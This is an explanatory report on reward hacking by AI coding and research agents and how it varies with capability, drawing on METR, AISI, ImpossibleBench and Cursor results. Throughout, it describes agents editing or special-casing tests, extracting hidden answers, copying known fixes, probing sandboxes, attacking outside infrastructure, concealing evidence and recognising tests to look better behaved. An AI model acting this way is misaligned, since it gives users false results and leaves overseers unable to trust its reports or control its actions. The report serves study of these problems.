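# How exploit discovery by AI agents changes with general and cyber capability

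## What it means for exploit discovery to rise with capability

AI agents are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and reading the results. Developers and outside evaluators usually score that work automatically, and an agent can sometimes raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the task better. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR described two such cases from its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). On one software task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the task's hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

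Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Evaluators often call it cheating, but they define it differently. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies the task disallows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves as a shortcut to the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that the word doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

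The environment is the task, tools, files and computer system that developers use to train or test an agent. The grader is the program or model that scores the agent's work. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Exploit discovery means finding a flaw in any of these that lets the agent score without doing the intended work.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), defines reward hacking formally. Let r\*(x, y) be the true worth of output y on task x, and r̃(x, y) the score that the grader gives it. The difference, Δ = r\* − r̃, is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. Some gap is hard to avoid because a grader maps many different behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a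 fabricated one may earn the same score. Capability matters in the search for outputs whose score differs from their true worth, though it is not part of the definition.

### Stumbling on a flaw and recognising one

The best-known early cases come from reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. A boat in a racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. A digital claw hovered in front of a ball and fooled the human judge into thinking it had grabbed the ball. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) says such systems find their exploits "more or less by accident". The system tries actions, a few of them happen to earn reward, and training reinforces those.

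An agent acting at random rarely finds exploits that take many steps. Suppose an exploit requires five particular actions in a row, with ten actions available at each step and no reward until the end. Random play hits that sequence once in 100,000 tries on average, and every further step makes it ten times rarer. Older hacks were therefore either simple or slow to learn, as the 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes.

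A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text that includes program code, manuals for testing tools, bug reports and accounts of other people's shortcuts. From a few files it can infer that a script computes the score, what the script checks and what it ignores, and it can plan all five steps before taking the first, without first receiving a reward. The evidence is in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works. Rogero reprints a passage in which an OpenAI model in training wrote of its tests, "They only call main and check return", and then planned a program that would report success without doing the real work. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale of some kind in 72% of hacking episodes.

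Language agents still find some exploits by trial and error. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and the solution hidden where an agent could find it. Models often needed several games, some won and some lost, to discover the exploit, and after using it once they were much more likely to use it again. This exploration took a handful of games within one session, whereas an RL system might need thousands of episodes. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of classic RL safety tasks, as text problems for language agents, which allows a closer comparison with RL systems.

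### Four senses of "more"

Most evaluators report a cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which they detect an attempted exploit. This rate is a lower bound on how often the model attempts exploits, and it depends on how the evaluator defines cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, averages the rate across 25 scenarios. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, uses AI judges to assess the final submitted solution, so they would miss an attempt that the agent abandoned halfway.

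How often a model attempts an exploit is separate from how often it succeeds. Rogero reports that Anthropic documented eighteen attempts by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and that two of them worked. A more capable model could make fewer attempts and still gain more unearned points.

Inventiveness is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels. At the first, a model pads its answers because graders favour length. At the second, it fabricates reasoning around a checkable answer. At the third, it exploits weaknesses in the judge, and at the fourth, it tampers with tests, tools or logs. They expect models to move up these levels as capability grows. The levels are at best a rough guide to skill, since rewriting a test file is at the top level but takes very little ingenuity. The number of steps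 in an exploit seems a better indicator, and Rogero sees that number rising across several sources.

A tally of reward-hacking incidents also doesn't measure how harmful each one was. In early 2026, a badly designed reward left several versions of ChatGPT with a habit of mentioning goblins. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. Each would count as one incident.

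### How evaluators measure capability

The simplest measure of general capability is the solve rate, the share of tasks a model completes, but cheating inflates it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. When they weren't told not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

A second measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result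 measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours. It also checks runs for reward hacks before publishing, since these can greatly change the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes.

Composite indices combine many benchmarks into a single number. They are convenient for ranking models but are a poor measure of any one skill. Some studies of reward hacking instead use only a single exam-style benchmark.

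The standard test of cyber capability is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string from a target system. The Decoder reports that AISI has a suite of 95 such tasks. AISI sorts its tasks into levels from technical non-expert to expert. It also builds ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain many steps into one attack. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Outside such exercises, agents can use the same skill to find zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to those responsible for fixing them.

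General and cyber capability are difficult to separate. AISI regards the recent gains in hacking as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, so a model that has improved at one has usually improved at the other. A chart of cheating against hacking skill would therefore look much the same whether general or cyber capability caused the cheating. Measured skill also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. AISI found that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the frontier seems to advance.

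### A model of an agent that cheats when stuck

A small formula shows how these quantities can pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to data. Suppose an agent always tries the honest route first and looks for an exploit only if that fails. Then

exploit rate = (1 − s) × f × w

where s is the honest solve rate, f the chance that the agent finds an exploit, and w its willingness to use one it has found. Researchers call w propensity: how readily a model uses an exploit it could use, as distinct from its ability to find one.

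| | s | f | w | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 5% |
| Strong model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3% | 30% |

The strong model is six times better at finding exploits, but it exploits slightly less often because it gets stuck one-seventh as often. If its f were 0.7, the two models would exploit equally often. On an impossible task, one with no legitimate solution by design or by mistake, both models get stuck, so the strong model exploits six times as often.

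Real benchmarks contain some broken tasks. With these numbers, the strong model has the higher overall exploit rate once about 2% of tasks are impossible, and at 10% it exploits in 5.7% of runs against the weak model's 3.65%. Two honest evaluators could therefore report opposite trends for the same pair of models because one had removed more of the broken tasks.

Being stuck makes agents more likely to cheat, but it only partly explains why they do. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty tasks, and more models tended to attempt cheats on tasks at the edge of their ability. The study judged difficulty by how much scores varied between runs, which is an imperfect measure because a task that every run fails shows no variation. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with things going badly. In 85% of cheating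 transcripts, this signal was higher in the three turns before the hack than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. However, 73% of the transcripts without cheating also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs hacked.

*BAITBENCH* fits the formula less well. Its shortcuts are optional, yet its judges classified 57.1% of the submissions they assessed as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, which is consistent with the idea that agents cheat when honest learning is hard. But the rate was only 16.3% on the no-signal classification task, where, judging by its name, there should be the least to learn honestly. Some agents evidently take shortcuts simply because they are available.

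The formula can cover agents that use exploits on tasks they could have solved if we add a second term, s × f × v. Here v is the agent's willingness to use an exploit on such a task. If v is 0.1 for both models, the weak model's rate rises from 3.5% to 3.8% and the strong model's from 3% to 8.4%. Even this low willingness makes the rate rise with capability, because the strong model finds many more exploits on tasks it could have solved without them.

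Distinguishing f from w is useful because the same training can push them in opposite directions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured separately how well models represented their evaluator and how often they hacked it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on the first measure and hacked at a rate of 0.08, while models with 7 to 8 billion scored 0.60 to 0.65 and hacked at rates of 0.45 to 0.50. Tuning a model to follow instructions and human preferences appeared to strengthen its representation of the evaluator, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking.

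Impossible tasks help measure w, because when s is zero and an obvious exploit is available, the cheating rate is close to w. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the usual design, a programming problem in which one visible test expects a wrong value. An honest agent either solves the problem and fails that test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent makes the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returns the wrong value for that test's input.

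Asking a model about shortcuts is no substitute for measuring its behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 endorsed no shortcut in any of 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of impossible coding tasks. The value of w can also change with context. In a quick and admittedly tentative experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 dropped from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

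### The rival answers

Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models get smarter, because a stronger optimiser exploits the grader's errors more. In their formula, f grows faster than the other terms. Rogero's survey for MIRI finds the evidence on frequency mixed. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of impossible coding tasks, gave the same result, except among Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found smaller reward-hacking gaps in stronger models. MIRI has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI and might have been expected to stress any rise, so its verdict of "mixed" deserves some weight.

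The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. The *SpecBench* gap is the difference between a model's score on tests it can see and its score on held-out tests. A weak model that writes brittle code will show a large gap even if it never looked for an exploit, so the gap reflects a good deal of s as well as f and w.

Another answer is that training determines the rate, mostly through w. AISI leans this way, having seen no clear trend with capability in its hacking tests. Gray Swan's results are the most striking evidence for this view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Capability alone seems unlikely to produce such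 a wide spread among recent models, and if the rate rose steadily with capability, some of the strongest models would not have the lowest rates. The Fable 5.2 experiment is a reason for caution, because a low rate may partly reflect a model having learned to recognize tests.

The rate could also stay flat while the damage grows. AISI argues that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm when they work, and that in cybersecurity a single attempt on the surrounding infrastructure could be serious. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how far frequency and severity can diverge. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI reported the same month that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks,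 which tamper with software that other people go on to install, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

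## METR's tests, from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR did more than any other evaluator to establish the claim that newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, hack more than older models. The claim drew wide attention in early 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the files that ran the game. Stockfish was so much stronger than the models that they could win only by tampering, for instance by altering the stored position. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 88% of runs and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 36%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never hacked.

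No model could win honestly, so these percentages combine the two remaining terms of the exploit-rate formula, skill at finding an exploit and willingness to use it. Palisade also left an obvious opening for tampering, so its figures are a poor guide to how often models hack in ordinary tests.

In June 2025, METR reported that o3 was hacking tasks that METR had written to measure skill. METR detected hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. One RE-Bench task asks for a faster version of a script that fine-tunes a language model, and o3 hacked it in every run. It tended to tamper with the scoring or hand in a copy of a model it had been given.

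METR's main explanation for the gap was that the agent can read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. RE-Bench also asks for the best score the agent can get, which probably contributed because the work is never finished and a shortcut never stops being useful. The concentration of hacks in a few tasks probably contributed too. If METR ran all seven tasks equally often, the one that o3 always hacked would alone account for about 14 of the 30 percentage points.

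An overall cheating rate for o3 therefore means little without the list of tasks it was measured on. At the rates METR found, o3 would cheat in about 3.6% of runs on a suite with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run, and in about 15% on a suite split evenly between the two.

METR also tried adding instructions against cheating, and they made little difference.

### The five-model replication

A 2025 replication tested o3, o1-preview and three Claude models on adapted versions of both tests and on two scenarios about shutting a model down. It reduced the RE-Bench task to a single question, in which the model had to write a plan and then the code changes, and used a Claude model as the judge. o3 hacked in 98% of runs, close to METR's own result. Across all the scenarios, o3 hacked by far the most, followed by o1-preview. Claude Opus 4 hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it was newer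 and more capable.

By mid-2025, the upward trend was clear among OpenAI's reasoning models but absent among Anthropic's. The chess runs suggest that willingness to exploit weaknesses explains much of the difference. When told to win at all costs, Opus 4 sometimes noted weaknesses in the setup but never used one, even with 100 steps instead of 20.

The replication also varied the instructions in the chess game. These are the shares of runs in which the two OpenAI models hacked:

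| Added instruction | o3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 16% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 0% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 4% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 2% |
| Win at all costs | 76% | 41% |

Telling o1-preview to win at all costs raised its rate by a factor of two and a half. The same instruction hardly changed the rate for o3, which already behaved as if it had been told this. o3 may have been an early case of an effect the researchers suggested might appear in future models. They thought heavy training on automatically scored tasks might produce it, since a model that treats every task as "win at all costs" will earn more reward on average.

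A plain request not to cheat cut o3's cheating rate in the chess game to a sixth of what it had been, but METR found that instructions barely helped. On the RE-Bench task, o3 kept hacking under almost every wording, except one that gave copying the reference solution as an example of what not to do. A general ban doesn't specify what counts as cheating, and on a task where the only stated goal is speed, o3 may have readily treated its shortcut as allowed.

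### The Frontier Risk Report

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises the findings. METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, and on how much the agent did to hide this, for example by lying to the user or erasing evidence.

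METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. METR also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its evidence differs in kind from Palisade's chess game. Because the incidents were collected without a count of all attempts, they can show that hard tasks lead agents to cheat, but not how much more a better model cheats.

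METR also found cheating among apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. Cheating should make up a growing share of successes as tasks get longer, even if the agent cheats at the same rate. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a pass in 5% of runs at every length. If it solves 80% of short tasks honestly, about 6% of its passes are false. If it solves only 10% of long tasks honestly, a third of its passes are false. Cheating therefore most distorts results on the longest tasks, which are the most informative about the strongest models.

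MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks in this work, shows how long such tasks have become. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR. An agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. By spring 2026, agents could complete versions that would take a person weeks. METR found agents strongest on work of this sort, where progress is easy to check, and much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. Easy checking also makes it possible to score such long tasks automatically, which gives an agent something to exploit. Agents' weakness at stealth may be one reason METR caught so many of them.

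### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and to Sol's raw chain of thought. METR used its standard time-horizon suite, which combines HCAST, RE-Bench and some shorter software tasks. An evaluation on this suite takes about 1,000 runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide how to score them.

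METR recorded Sol's unusually high cheating rate on its ReAct harness, a simple program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. It gave no percentage, but it did publish what happened to Sol's time horizon under three ways of scoring the cheating runs:

| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
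| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A hypothetical example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. An agent attempts a 16-hour task six times. It solves the task honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats successfully four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if cheating counts as success. Excluding the cheating runs gives 50%, but leaves only two attempts.

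METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This assumes that the agent would have failed without the exploit, which is reasonable for an agent that cheats because it is stuck. But some agents cheat on tasks they could have solved, and the method underestimates what they can do. If Sol often did this, the 11.3-hour figure is too low.

Counting cheating as success instead overstates Sol's software ability. When Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer, it showed some skill at finding flaws in a test, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Accepting a horizon of 270 hours would mean crediting Sol with weeks of software work it didn't do.

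The runs left after METR dropped the cheating ones aren't a random sample. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Dropping runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every run of those tasks. This missing data is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end nearly 900 times its lower end.

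The horizon can move this far because it depends on where a fairly flat curve crosses 50%. A curve of the kind METR fits can take the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take β = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. An agent that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours. If its success rate rises to 85%, its horizon becomes about 290 hours. The success rate has not even doubled, but the horizon is 25 times as long and lies far outside the range that METR considers reliable.

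Sol's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest. That ratio indicates how heavily the measurement depends on the cheating runs, but it is a much weaker indicator of how often Sol cheated. If Sol always cheated on a few long tasks, the ratio could be large even if it did not cheat on most of the others. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

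### Whether capability explains Sol's record

METR's assessment of Sol gives little support to the idea that cheating rises with capability. Sol cheated more than any other model METR had tested, and it was also OpenAI's newest and most capable model. But METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so its lead in cheating was much clearer than any lead in ability.

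Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour time horizon roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the same day it added its warning about readings above 16 hours. If Mythos had the longer horizon and cheated less on the same harness, ability can't fully explain the cheating here either.

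However, cheating shortens a model's horizon under METR's standard method, so Sol ranks below Mythos partly because it cheated. The interval of 5 to 40 hours is also wide enough that the two models could be equally capable.

The ranking also depends on the test setup. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. In the security company Dreadnode's study of hacking exercises, Kouremetis compared three prompts across 22 models. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Average cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but it rose in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. Because the same prompt can affect models differently, a ranking from one setup may not hold in another.

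Part of any rise in detected cheating between o3 in 2025 and Sol in 2026 could also come from better detection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for February describes improvements to the automated monitors that METR uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, and better monitors find more cheating in the same behaviour. The change in monitors matters less for comparisons between models that METR tested within a few months of each other.

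A comparison with GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, avoids some of these problems because OpenAI made and tested both models. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its employees with the new model in place of the old one. According to Transformer, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of tasks, far more often than GPT-5.5 did. This category is broader than reward hacking, since it included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

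OpenAI said the model behaved this way because it was too eager to complete the task and read the user's instructions too permissively. Both explanations concern the model's willingness to behave this way more than its skill. But persistence also helps an agent finish long tasks honestly, so a developer that rewards persistence may get more capability and more cheating from the same training. Capability and cheating would then rise together without either causing the other.

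### When detected cheating falls

METR found Sol's record partly reassuring because the model was fairly overt in cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

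The argument assumes that the visible misbehaviour is representative of the rest, and there are reasons to doubt that. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Apollo Research, which also tested Sol, found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer points out that Sol might have been worse at recognising tests, or better at keeping quiet about them. METR saw substantial awareness of the situation and reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

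Overreach fell sharply within months on a test OpenAI built after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, in which Sol took part. The test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that the newer Astra never did. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. If the result holds up elsewhere, a developer can raise capability and sharply reduce this kind of overreach in the same release. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and fixes are most likely to work on known failures.

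Results for Anthropic's models give a reason to check low cheating rates closely. On a benchmark still in development, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In some of the runs that the grader marked as cheating, Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code in ways that changed what the solution did. These runs looked like false alarms at first because Fable's account of its work seemed honest, and a reviewer who relied on that account would have recorded an even lower rate. Fable also exploited weaknesses in a separate public coding task.

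METR's later work doesn't settle whether cheating has since risen or fallen. By 20 November 2026, the list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had only one entry after Sol, for Claude Opus 5.5. In that evaluation, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess its alignment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's update on the capabilities of public models.

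The update addresses one weakness that the Sol evaluation exposed, the shortage of tasks long enough to measure the best models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of them useful. Human scoring removes the test script that an agent might exploit, but an agent could still impress the scorer with unsound work.

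METR also wants evidence that pre-release tests cannot provide. It proposes that developers share details of internal incidents so outsiders can analyse whether training is suppressing signs of worse misalignment.

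## ImpossibleBench and Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Two studies of coding agents most strongly support the idea that more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating and counted how many they passed. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) examined whether agents were fixing software bugs themselves or copying existing fixes. Jain wrote for Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and trains its own coding model.

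### Tests that contradict the task

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. Many coding benchmarks score an agent by whether its program passes such tests. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two of these benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the tasks' written descriptions.

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds a £5 delivery charge to orders under £50 and nothing to larger ones. One test checks that a £60 order costs £60. The "one-off" version changes this test to require £65. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires £65 for the same order. A function that follows the description fails both versions. To pass the one-off version, an agent could write a special rule for orders of exactly £60 or edit the test.

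The instructions told agents to prioritize the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong. Any passing run therefore violated the instructions, so the researchers could count cheating without relying on a judge to interpret each run.

ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes real bugs in large open-source projects. For SWE-bench, the paper confirmed that both the known correct fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. This check wasn't possible for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

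### Which models cheated, and how

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Zhong and colleagues compared the rates with each model's score on the original benchmark and concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. Among the Claude models, however, the newer and more capable Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

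The LiveCodeBench results fit the general conclusion less well. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks and 1% of the conflicting ones, while the older o3 cheated on 33% of the conflicting ones.

The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, some wrote special cases for the tests' inputs, some changed what counted as equal so that one answer satisfied two contradictory checks, and some kept a record of earlier calls and gave a different answer the second time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cheats. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

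OpenAI's models were clearly more inventive, but inventiveness didn't simply follow capability, because Opus 4.1 was also a strong model and mostly used the crudest method. The instructions may also have played a part. They forbade editing the tests, and an agent that writes a special case for a test obeys that rule while defeating its purpose.

### Stricter instructions and closed tests

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-5's rate reached 92% with looser prompts but fell to 1% with the strictest one, which told agents to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt contradicted itself on these tasks, because it told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. But both models stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the instruction to pass the tests,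 so they evidently treated passing as the goal anyway.

Wording had less effect on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human helped more. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The standard setup returned failed submissions and asked for another attempt, which probably pushed some agents towards cheating. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate across all the models from 33% to 38%.

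Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks and worked well against Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests to cheat. Agents could still write code that handled the test inputs as special cases.

### What impossible tasks isolate

An impossible task can't be solved honestly, so the exploit-rate formula reduces to f × w, where f is the chance of finding an exploit and w is the willingness to use it. A stronger model's skill at honest work can therefore lower its cheating rate on ordinary tasks but not on impossible ones.

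However, the design doesn't separate a model's ability to find exploits from its willingness to use them, and it counts only successful cheating. Suppose two models each try to cheat in 60% of runs, and the weaker model succeeds in 50% of its attempts while the stronger succeeds in 90%. Their measured cheating rates would be 30% and 54%, even though they are equally willing to cheat. This effect could explain some of the rise that Zhong and colleagues found.

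ImpossibleBench found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy than on those of harder tasks, which also suggests that skill matters. Zhong and colleagues think that an agent needs time to understand a complicated project even to find a shortcut.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, planted clues that led to an answer and measured separately how often models found the clues and how often they cheated after finding one. On four tasks, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models did, and they cheated less often after finding one. This supports the view that newer models are both better at finding ways to cheat and more willing to use them. Newer models didn't cheat more in every case, though, since GPT-5 cheated in 95% of creative-writing runs and the newer GPT-6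 Astra in 35%.

Phan and colleagues also object to using impossible tasks to test honesty. An obvious contradiction can leave an agent unsure what the user wants, and an agent that corrects a faulty test and says so has arguably repaired the task. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) required agents to give a reason for each action on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. They found cheating in 18 of 197 runs by Qwen3-235B and 31 of 203 by Mistral Large 3. The agents stated the cheat openly in 44 of those 49 runs.

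Agents can behave differently when a task seems impossible, even if its difficulty stays the same. Phan and colleagues reran a chess test in which agents could consult a chess engine. When the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. Changing one sentence to ask about their ability "with other players" lowered the rates to 15% and 0%, although the opponent was Stockfish both times. The objection is weaker for the main ImpossibleBench results, because the strict prompt told agents exactly what to do about a faulty test.

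### Newer models on impossible tasks

The ImpossibleBench rates describe models from 2025, which all have stronger successors now. Later results come from other sets of impossible tasks, so only rates from the same set can be compared reliably. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's test results, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, against 45.0% for the less capable Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The decline among Claude models therefore seems to have continued into 2026, and the newer model responded more to the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of the impossible coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

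Impossible tasks can also lead models to do something more serious than tamper with a test. Anthropic found that models sometimes look for holes in their sandbox when breaking out is the only way to do what the user asked. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of the company's automated behaviour audit.

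### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

Cursor audited tasks that agents could solve honestly. SWE-bench Pro consists of problems from actively maintained software projects, and many of the problems require changes to several files. The projects' developers have already solved these problems, so the solutions are often on the public web. They may also be in the project's version history, if the agent's copy includes later changes.

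Jain had an auditor model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix online in 57% of runs and had taken it from the version history in 9%. In 63% of successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known fix.

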